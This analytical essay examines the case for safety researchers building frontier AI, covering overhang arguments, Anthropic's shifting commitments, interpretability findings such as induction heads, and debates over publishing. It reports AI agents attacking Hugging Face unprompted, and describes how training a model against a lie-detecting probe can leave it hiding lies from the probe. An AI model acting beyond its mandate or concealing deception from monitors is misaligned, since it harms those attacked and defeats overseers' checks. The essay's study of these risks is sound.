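In 2019 the researchers who had developed RLHF at OpenAI wanted to practise on a language model that could talk sensibly about human values, but no such model existed. Dario Amodei, who ran the company's safety team, told the journalist Karen Hao that year that he wanted to build one. *What just happened?*, by Ngo, quotes the passage from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Irving remembers that the team struggled to make its models obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-3, scaling up training to 10,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-3. By Ngo's account he also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. He then left to co-found Anthropic.

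So by 2020 some safety researchers were building the most powerful language models in the world, and giving safety as a reason for it.

### Three premises

The case for building frontier models in order to make them safe combines three claims: the dangerous properties of AI appear only in large models, somebody will build those models anyway, and a careful builder gains influence over other builders.

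Amodei explained the first claim to Hao by saying that nobody knew what artificial general intelligence would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties and hoped to learn from handling them. Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues, turned this into a research programme. It argues that anyone who can address a problem directly needs "a good excuse for not doing so". Researchers used to have one, because no general, highly capable AI existed to study, but the paper argues that large language models had changed this. The team trained a series of these models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and tried simple ways to make them helpful, honest and harmless, such as a long prompt that showed an assistant behaving well. These methods helped larger models more, and did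 not make the large models less capable.

That is decent evidence that small models are a poor guide to large ones. It doesn't show that a safety researcher needs the largest model, since GPT-3 was a year older and had more than three times as many parameters. Ngo objects that the team was inventing an assistant in order to have one to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer, and he finds it absurd that Anthropic called this tackling alignment directly. His objection is a little unfair, because OpenAI was turning GPT-3 into an assistant at about the same time and somebody had to study such systems. But the first premise could justify any new ability, because every new ability gives safety researchers something new to study.

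One of Ngo's commenters doubted that seeing safety problems early is worth much. The commenter argued that companies will work on a problem once it becomes obvious. If nobody had hurried, the problem would have become obvious later, with just as much time left to solve it and more years beforehand to work on the problems that companies have no reason to address. Another commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to stop until somebody solves it. In that case, there is little time after the problem is discovered, so starting early helps.

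The second premise is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. A commenter on Ngo's essay argued that the people who build AI will inevitably build it, so those people should care about the risk. In the commenter's view, if everyone who worried about the risk had left the field fifteen years ago, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, and no heads of AI companies would now be warning senators. Hao, by contrast, thinks only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Sam Altman's talent for raising money, could have started a race on this scale. Ngo thinks she underrates how quickly computing gets cheaper. The commenter does concede that progress would have been slower without the people who worried. The premise only covers whether powerful AI arrives, so someone who proposes to speed it up also needs a claim about its timing.

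People use the same premise to decide whether to take a particular job. Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety work at the frontier labs helps the companies sell products and recruit idealists. A commenter replied that if you turn down the job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it, and that this probably justified taking capabilities jobs too. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that lists lab jobs, defended the listings, telling Ellen that working at a lab, even in a role unrelated to safety, can be the best step for some readers.

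Ellen replied that this argument treats each applicant as if nobody else were deciding. A charity that advises a whole community can change what the community considers acceptable work, which has a bigger effect than changing who fills one vacancy. 80,000 Hours had also suggested that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen pointed out that staff at each of the three leading labs could be telling themselves that the other two are the less cautious projects.

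Amodei calls the third premise the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's founders expected other companies to adopt its published safety methods and to copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

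There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's word. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. But Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

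Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, doesn't rely on the third premise either. In his exchange with Ngo, he said that accelerating a preferred AI company is very unlikely to be the best option for someone trying to improve the world. He recommended outside evaluators, government institutes and the labs' safety teams instead. He also thinks joining a lab to gain political leverage inside it is a weak plan for safety-minded people. Marks has an obvious interest in thinking well of his employer's strategy, so his doubts carry some weight.

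### The overhang argument

A person could accept all three premises and still want to build slowly. According to the overhang argument, which Christiano used to defend RLHF, building slowly is itself dangerous because somebody may later use the stored-up potential all at once. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had discussed this as a background consideration in their 2008 debate, and people later began to use it as a reason to hurry.

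Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year whatever AI companies do, and models become dangerous at 16 units. If companies always use all the computing power available, starting with 1 unit in year 0, they train models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units. The dangerous model arrives in year 4, after several smaller ones that people could learn from. If companies instead agree to stay at 1 unit and the agreement breaks down in year 4, they jump straight from 1 unit to 16. The dangerous model still arrives in year 4, but without the intermediate models to learn from.

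Altman used an argument like this in conversation in 2022 or 2023, and in a blog post. As Ngo recalls it, Altman said faster algorithmic progress would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Christiano applied the idea to other inputs. He wrote that if few people invest in AI agents (language models set up to act on their own), easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder", so investing more now would significantly slow progress later. He thought avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make the change more abrupt when they noticed. He also preferred that the training run for a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because slowing the growth of spending now means faster growth later from a lower base.

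Ngo replies that progress normally takes time, so starting earlier gets you further. An overhang argument works only if some other input holds progress back regardless, and he complains that people often just assumed one. On that basis they defended speeding up algorithms, investment, public awareness and the techniques for getting more out of existing models. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever no safety person has yet decided to work on. Some safety advocates in Washington worked on getting visas for AI researchers. Others have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values.

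Chip supply was the best candidate for a fixed limit, but it turned out not to be fixed. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. In the example above, suppose computing power doubles every year only because chatbots earn the money to pay for it, and would otherwise double every two years. If companies hold back until year 4, only 4 units exist by then, and 16 units arrive in year 8. Restraint still causes a jump from 1 unit to 4, but it delays the arrival of 16 units by four years. Ellen made a similar point in 2024, asking how the labs could buy up chips to the point of shortage without leading Nvidia to make more.

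People on the other side have largely given up the overhang argument. Marks, who defends much of Christiano's record, calls the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. The commenter who defended the people building AI once found the argument extremely convincing, but now doubts that progress would have been much faster after a four-year delay. Ngo adds that many in the field, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone. If that happened, a shortage of chips would not slow the final stage of progress, so having used up the spare chips early would offer no protection. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks nobody can consistently believe both this idea and the overhang argument.

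Ngo thinks Altman's mistake was motivated. He says he realised that Altman had been lying about his motives when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the surplus of computing power that Altman had warned about. Altman may have changed his mind once ChatGPT showed how much demand there was, and Ngo reports no explanation from him. There is less evidence about most other people's motives. Someone can sincerely believe in an overhang of agents without believing in an overhang of chips, and Ngo accepts that one bottleneck can sometimes matter. If each person in a field sincerely defends the input they work on, together they will still defend every input.

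### How a chain of reasons becomes a circle

In a comment below his essay, Ngo suggested sorting research by how directly it addresses the problem. Type 1 work aims directly at the hard parts of alignment. Type 2 work aims to produce more type 1 work, type 3 work aims to produce more type 2 work, and so on. He called the scheme blunt, but better than anything the field had used.

He then used it to retell the field's history, in what he calls a very stylised form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did type 1 work, as did Christiano when he was developing the theory of iterated amplification before joining OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano said he was doing type 2 work, and people began to treat it as a central example of alignment research. Amodei claimed to be doing type 3 work, saying that larger models would help research like Christiano's. Nobody publicly challenged Amodei's reasons,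 so people came to see him as a central example of someone who cares about alignment, which helped him build Anthropic.

Each extra step makes the safety benefit less likely. If half of all type 3 projects lead to useful type 2 work, and half of that leads to useful type 1 work, then a type 3 project has a one in four chance of helping with the problem itself. When the type 3 project is a larger model, the gain in capabilities is immediate and doesn't depend on either step. The project can still be worth doing, as building telescopes is for astronomers, but a careful person would discount the safety benefit and count the risk from added capabilities in full.

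The chain can also fail to reach type 1. For example, a company might train a larger model because its alignment researchers need a capable system to study. The researchers learn how to make the model follow instructions, which counts as alignment research because it prepares for more powerful models. The company then sells the improved model and spends the income on a still larger one, again to give its alignment researchers a capable system to study. Each step is justified on safety grounds only by another step. Ngo says that the community can no longer tell circular arguments from sound ones, though he doesn't claim that any particular person has endorsed a circle like this. Someone could ask which type 1 result each project is supposed to make possible, and check a few years later whether anyone had produced it.

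While at OpenAI, Amodei worked on the scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The paper did a lot to persuade academics that general AI was plausible. Ngo cited it as proof that Amodei would not hold back even a paper that so directly sped up the field, but later added a note retracting this because of additional evidence. His essay still says the paper's release counts against the idea that Amodei was following a coherent plan, but the release no longer supports a charge that Amodei refused to make a sacrifice.

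Ngo also compares arguments for speeding up AI in order to make it safe with the reasoning of an investor who believes the market is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts. The plan can work, but it depends on predicting what others making the same calculation will do, and following it makes the bubble bigger. William Saunders, who had worked on WebGPT, notes that there were plausible arguments from consequences for joining the Manhattan Project, and plausible arguments for using the bombs on Japan. He concludes that people whose picture of the world may be wrong or corrupted do better to follow principles than to pick whichever action seems to have the best results.

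### Weighing the acceleration

One commenter pointed out to Ngo that the people he criticises mostly agree that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but believe the benefits of their work outweigh the harm. Ngo concedes that he can't show they are wrong. The commenter also feared that a norm against hard-to-check arguments would rule out many good strategies along with the bad ones.

Another commenter replied that people should lose some credibility if they promised at the start to advance alignment more than capabilities, then mostly advanced capabilities, and now justify this by saying it put people who worry about AI in positions of power. This commenter guessed that 90 per cent of the safety-minded people at Anthropic work on capabilities, and argued that if they had all refused, there could have been many more independent safety groups and larger safety teams at other companies.

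The first commenter conceded part of this. They thought it implausible that the whole safety community had left alignment worse off than if it had never existed, but found it more plausible that Anthropic's founders had promised differential progress and so far delivered the reverse, especially if the company drew people away from safety work.

The disagreement was over what to compare Anthropic with. Almost any safety work at Anthropic counts in its favour if the alternative is a world with no safety researchers. If the same people would otherwise have done safety work somewhere else, Anthropic has to show that owning a frontier model helped them achieve more than they would have there. This second comparison is fairer for a founder who had that choice, but a founder who owns shares in the company has a reason to prefer the first.

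### Anthropic's changing commitments

Many people in the field believe that Anthropic once promised not to push the frontier. Ngo writes that Amodei intended the company not to advance capabilities but never discussed this publicly, so nobody could hold him to it. Anthropic did publicly describe some restraint in March 2023, when its *Core Views on AI Safety* said that it generally did not publish its capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *Core Views* described these practices but did not promise that Anthropic would never build the best model. It also said that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers would struggle to work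 on them without access to such systems.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is good evidence of sincerity, and Ngo gives the company credit for it. A company that only wanted money would have launched first, and Anthropic let OpenAI have ChatGPT's success. But Ellen noted in 2024 that Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable. By September 2026, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described the frontier as dominated by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

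The clearest change in a written promise came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The first version, from 2023, matched safeguards to each model's abilities and pledged to pause if the safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Defenders of the new version say it makes the company disclose more about its risks, sets out what the industry would have to do to keep them low, and invites outsiders to judge publicly whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

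A sincere believer in the three premises might well make this change. If a careful company gains influence by staying near the front, it loses that influence by stopping while its rivals continue. But the premises implied the same in 2023, when Anthropic made the stronger pledge. It may have hoped that other companies would copy the pledge or that governments would make it law, and been disappointed. Self-interest would lead to the same sequence, since a promise to pause restricts a company little while the pause is remote and much more when it is close. The revision is therefore consistent with both sincere belief and self-interest. It is also evidence against the Race to the Top, because the rivals' behaviour led Anthropic to lower its standard.

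In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked the US government to go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That month Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

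In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits on progress, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

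This is roughly what we would expect from people who sincerely hold the first premise. Someone who builds dangerous models to study them should at some point have models worth studying, and then want time to study them. Amodei says that point has arrived. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the alignment risks of that year's models was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

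The comparison with bacteria is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim in its first paper, in 2021, that language models were already capable enough for researchers to tackle alignment directly. Models were treated as too primitive when the question was whether to slow down, even though they had been treated as good enough to study when the question was whether to build more of them. Amodei could answer that the paper dealt with helpfulness and honesty, whereas he was writing about deception, cyberattacks and agents that act on their own. That is a real difference, but someone who had weighed the evidence the same way in both cases would probably have been less dismissive about 2023.

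The September essay also asked little of Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the company committed only to inspection on its own, and that any actual slowdown depended on others. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down without giving up their commercial advantage. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and some readers took the essay for marketing. A sincere person might still have written it this way, because a company that slows down alone may only let a competitor take the lead.

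Ngo complained in August that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier. In September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae observes that Amodei's essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point and differs only on what to do next.

In *Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, regardless of what its rivals did, to improve its security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown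 in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller research projects continued.

Self-interest doesn't obviously predict a delay of this kind. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as at the old pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from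 the essay.

Tech Trenches also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic said the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress. This disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. Protecting the weights is also a commercial motive, since they are among the most valuable things the company owns. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or decide when the company has done enough to start.

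Amodei's proposals for legislation are a somewhat better test than the delay, because a law would bind Anthropic too. He wants regulators to be able to block training, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor. Mynavi News adds that he would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. A leading company may welcome expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out, but it has less reason to want more liability or a waiting period, which would hold back the company with the best model most.

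Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what would persuade the company of that. Ngo would like people in Amodei's position to name the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say publicly when they change their minds or those beliefs turn out to be wrong. The delayed training run could be a small test of this. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by January. If Anthropic published its standard for "good enough" beforehand, outsiders could see whether the company kept to it after a rival released a better model.

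## Interpretability research and the decision to publish

Amodei wants more time mainly because researchers can now learn so much from studying the models. One way to study a model is interpretability, which means working out what a neural network computes internally. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation step by step. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, a critic of Anthropic's early alignment papers, praises the company's early interpretability research as good science.

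Developers don't write the rules a language model follows, and after training nobody knows what most of its billions of parameters do. A safety researcher would like to know, for instance, whether a model that gives a reassuring answer has internally computed a different one. But people who understand a machine can often improve it. They may design a better architecture, which is the arrangement of parts that developers choose before training, or find better ways to train an existing one, such as checking what the model has failed to learn or rewarding it for what happens inside it. The best-documented example concerns architecture.

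### What an induction head does

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many small components called attention heads. At each token, a head copies information from some of the earlier tokens. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described induction heads, which continue patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes the model more likely to write B.

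Suppose the model's input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer adds information to each token's representation about the token before it, so the representation of "sat" includes the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same two steps then produce "on", "the" and "mat". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

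The Anthropic team suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read so far, including examples of a task in the prompt. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied it for safety reasons, because a model that learns as it reads is harder to predict and because this ability appears suddenly during training, as a dangerous one might.

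The team studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved sharply. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. The team acknowledged that it had only correlations for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of test on somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference.

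### What H3 took from it

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. State space models avoid this by updating a running summary at each token, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Most of them worked at Stanford, and none worked at Anthropic.

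"Hungry Hungry Hippos" borrowed the idea that in-context learning depends on simple recall skills, and tested small models on two of them. In the first test, a model read 30 tokens and had to name the one that had followed a special marker. Guessing scores 5 per cent. A transformer scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 35.6 and 6.8. In the second test, associative recall, the model read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to answer "2" when given "a". The state space models did better on this test but still made many mistakes.

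Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably retain a token that followed some event, or compare tokens far apart, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the last few tokens, much as the first head in an induction circuit records the previous token. Another part can store a token for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies signals together so that they act as gates, storing "2" only if "a" came just before and releasing it only when "a" appears again. H3 scored 100 per cent on the first test and 99.8 per cent on the second.

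They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

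Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the better of the old designs and the transformer, which is a real capabilities externality of a safety project. H3 attracted notice, though, for beating the transformer by a full point when combined with two attention layers. The older GSS design beat it by 0.8 with the same two layers, so H3 improved on GSS by only 0.2 in the combined model. Two attention layers are enough to form an induction head, so they probably supplied much of the skill H3 was meant to add.

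Anthropic's paper may not have been essential even to the 0.2. Fu and colleagues took the associative recall test from a 2016 paper and based the layout of H3 partly on earlier work on forms of attention that need less computation. The combined model also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but this was because it uses state space layers, which is unrelated to induction heads.

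*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) built on H3 and drew on the induction-heads study, according to a LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. The post's author doubted that either paper would bring powerful AI much closer, because the architecture seemed unlikely to become the best available, but still concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, because H3 had shown that understanding a system can lead to a more capable one.

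Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied in the comments that as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted as models grew. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Such advances so rarely last that we learn little from each failure, but one that did last could matter a great deal.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a longer record, crediting sustained study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models. It counts informal analysis, guided by intuition and trial and error, as interpretability. Chan may not have meant to include such work, so both claims could be true.

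### Whether to publish

H3 alarmed safety researchers on Twitter, and Chan says this helped prompt *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), a post he wrote with Marius Hobbhahn. They wanted researchers to decide case by case, comparing how far each finding would advance alignment with how far it would advance capabilities, and to share riskier findings with fewer people. They call this differential publishing. A dangerous result might go only to a few trusted colleagues as a private document. A less dangerous one could go on LessWrong, where many readers care about alignment, then to a preprint server, and then to a conference.

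They thought the riskiest findings were basic insights into how networks work, and that another example of a known mechanism carried little risk. They also warned that most of the harm would come from a few papers, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

Some results are hard to place on this scale. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. This helps explain why an ability appears suddenly, which the Anthropic team wanted to know for safety. It might also help someone decide how long the training texts should be.

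The decision to publish also affects the researcher's career. Hobbhahn and Chan list feedback and faster progress among the benefits of publishing, along with attention from employers, legitimacy with grant-makers and, for academics, the publications their careers depend on. They acknowledge these career benefits openly, and a career in alignment can serve alignment. But the researcher who has to estimate a paper's danger is usually the one whose career would benefit from publishing it. Hobbhahn and Chan advise asking someone more senior when in doubt, but this helps only a little, because senior people in a field have usually built their reputations on its methods. Nobody in the debate identified a paper whose author had played down a risk in order to publish, so these incentives are evidence that a conflict of interest exists, but not that it has biased researchers' judgments of risk.

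The post also included the views of other people, among them Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote the comparison of AI companies with the tobacco industry. Casper said that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. He wanted any risky work that does go ahead to be done by people who have given up their share of possible windfalls. This would address the financial conflict of interest but not the need for publications.

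Neel Nanda also thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice to publish. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard and wanted the field to grow quickly and include academics. But he hoped the field would reward understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better became high-status. As a core contributor to the induction-heads paper, Nanda had an interest in thinking such papers worth publishing, and he also knew their contents better than most people. He named induction heads as an example of the direct effect on capabilities that worried him.

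Readers of the post disagreed about how the relative sizes of the two fields should affect the decision to publish. One argued that publishing must help interpretability relatively more, since far fewer people work on it than on capabilities. A commenter on the H3 case study drew the opposite conclusion from much the same imbalance, arguing that capabilities researchers would find most of the uses because they are more numerous and their problem is easier. Neither conclusion follows from headcounts alone, because the effect also depends on how much a given finding helps each group, which nobody had measured.

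That commenter recommended studying only what is relevant to alignment, such as how a model represents values, and publishing selectively. Others objected that a narrow search finds only the problems people already know to look for. Another reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post approvingly quoted the view that tools improve when thousands of people use them, so good public tools would be worth having even if capabilities arrived six months sooner.

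A researcher whom the post calls only Lucius thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad, and that the understanding needed for alignment would probably bring large capability gains too. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected alignment benefits and capability gains to rise together. If so, a researcher can't use the same harmless record both to reassure critics and to ask for money. Researchers have a reason to stress how powerful their methods will become when they apply for a safety grant, and how weak the methods are when they defend a publication. A funder could ask for both estimates at once.

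The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gone much further in 2018, when it made non-disclosure the default for its research. Ngo says it did so out of worry about capabilities externalities. Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal has researchers judge each result and may well lead them to publish, whereas MIRI's policy keeps a result private if the researcher doesn't consider the question or can't settle it. This leaves somewhat less room for guesses that suit the researcher, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check the work or tell whether any is being done.

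Ngo would not restrict which questions people study. In his exchange with Marks, he named the induction-heads study among the work he most admires, although it is the standard example of an externality. His choice is consistent with his view that people can't reliably predict the effects of research and should pursue deep understanding instead. It also means that the kind of research he prefers doesn't guard against capability gains.

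### Credit for work that stays private

Kulveit's Prague group is an example of what researchers can lose by withholding ideas. It kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, and Kulveit thinks that if it had pursued them, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. He says it got "~zero credit" instead, which is hard to check. A commenter on Ngo's essay found records of about $2 million in grants to the group, so funders did value something it did. Kulveit replied that his general point still held.

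Kulveit also thinks public credit goes to the wrong people. Daniel Kokotajlo won wide respect for leaving OpenAI and warning about the company, but he argues that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had never joined would have had trouble getting noticed at all. Ngo thought there had been an opening for such a person, but conceded that Ben Hoffman, who criticised OpenAI early, had received little attention from the wider community.

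Ngo mainly answered that groups that give credit for restraint, for instance by noticing who turns down a job, will achieve more in the long run. He was content for them to stay small and leave out people who can't keep up the sacrifice. Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would rather not die. He thought anyone who kept the danger in mind would find the choice easy.

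Kulveit doubted that most people work this way. He said that their beliefs shift until the rewarding action seems harmless or even helpful, and that they seldom decide to do harm for money. In his view, intelligence only gives them better justifications. If he is right about this motivated reasoning, Ngo's answer works only for a small group of unusual people in the field. Ngo accepted most of this and said he was focused more on improving the best people than the average. He bases his prediction that such groups will do better mainly on the early rationalists, a small community that gained influence fast.

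Somebody suggested that a researcher could publish a hash of a dangerous idea, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. If others later found the same idea, the researcher could release the text, and anyone could check that it produced the code. A commenter who had considered this said that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which is too much effort for something you don't intend to do. Another pointed out that having an idea is a small part of making it work. A funder who paid for hashes would therefore reward plausible notes. The scheme also can't credit somebody who avoided a line of research, and as one reader told Kulveit, anyone can claim not to have done something.

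### The opposite pressure inside a lab

University researchers usually gain from publishing, but a frontier lab may gain from keeping its researchers' work secret. Marks told Ngo that he now publishes less of his work at Anthropic than before. Some of it is too routine, some would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes models more commercially valuable. To publish this last kind, he would have to fight colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors.

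Marks offered publication as a test of his motives. If he would be glad for every developer to have a result, he probably wasn't working on it just to put Anthropic ahead. He admitted that publishing less was "maybe a bad sign" about his choice of work. Ngo compared him to an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, and who would also struggle to publish. Marks's remedy is to require labs to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research they make public.

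Colleagues who want to protect a commercial lead and colleagues who fear a faster race both ask for silence, so an outsider can't infer the motive from it. Also, if labs hold back the safety results that most improve their products, published safety research will look less useful for capabilities than safety research as a whole is. Chan's observation that no interpretability-inspired advance had lasted covered only the advances he knew of, and a company that had found a lasting one would have had good reason to keep quiet.

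In 2023, readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued about whether such pressure reached Anthropic's interpretability team. One guessed that the rest of the company was pressing the team hard for insights that would help with capabilities. Another expected that the team chose its own research and that the company influenced it through hiring and culture. The first reader then suggested a milder version, in which researchers want to impress the people around them, who are most excited by better models. No one offered evidence from inside the team. The milder version is more plausible because it doesn't require a manager to instruct anyone, but that would also make it harder to detect.

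### Training on what the tools find

Interpretability could also raise capabilities by improving training, and here the commercial interest is more direct. In 2023, Nanda suggested that researchers try using interpretability to assist RLHF. He expected this to help both alignment and capabilities, and wanted to find out whether it worked or just broke the interpretability tools and made failures more subtle.

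The danger is easiest to see with a probe, a small program that detects some property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a model lies in 100 answers out of 1,000 and a probe detects 90 of the lies. Developers then train the model to avoid answers that the probe flags, until it flags nothing. The model may have stopped telling those 90 lies and still tell the 10 that the probe missed, or it may still tell all 100 but represent them in a way the probe can't detect. The probe's output is the same in both cases. Hobbhahn and Chan warned about this problem, which they called leaking the test set, and recommended keeping some tests in reserve. A second probe not used in training might distinguish the two cases, but only until someone trains on that one too.

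In 2026, Marks argued for practical use, telling Ngo that many interpretability researchers consider their field unhealthy, full of shoddy work and illusory progress, and that useful applications are a good way to tell which insights are real. Using an explanation of a model to fix a fault tests whether the explanation is more than attractive. But the quickest way to pass such a test is often to improve the model, and Nanda didn't want the field to prize that kind of success.

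A company that sells interpretability, such as the start-up Goodfire, has a financial stake in this argument. Its customers may be more willing to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes than for one they understand better. Revenue from those sales could also fund tools that a university could not afford to build. A customer judging whether such a product has made a model safer would need results from a probe that the seller had not used in training, preferably run by someone other than the seller.

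## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability

Outsiders can rarely test the inside of a company's model themselves, so they mostly judge its safety by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A company can report a better safety score for each new model, but the score may have gone up only because the model is better at answering questions of any kind.

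In a LessWrong post titled *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term for making a project look better for alignment than it is. He expected more of this as the field attracted money and people. His example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate all the world's software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". One reader remembered hearing "safetywashing" often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018, though Scholl had searched for the word before writing and found little. The word now usually means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

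In the comments, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a questionnaire in which researchers who claim that their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe would have to explain how. Another reader thought this would make things worse, because almost any AI paper helps in some corner case and people would mostly learn to talk about safety. This reader had spent two years on a forecasting platform before deciding that it didn't matter much for alignment. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw a deeper problem in that nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is, whereas anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions.

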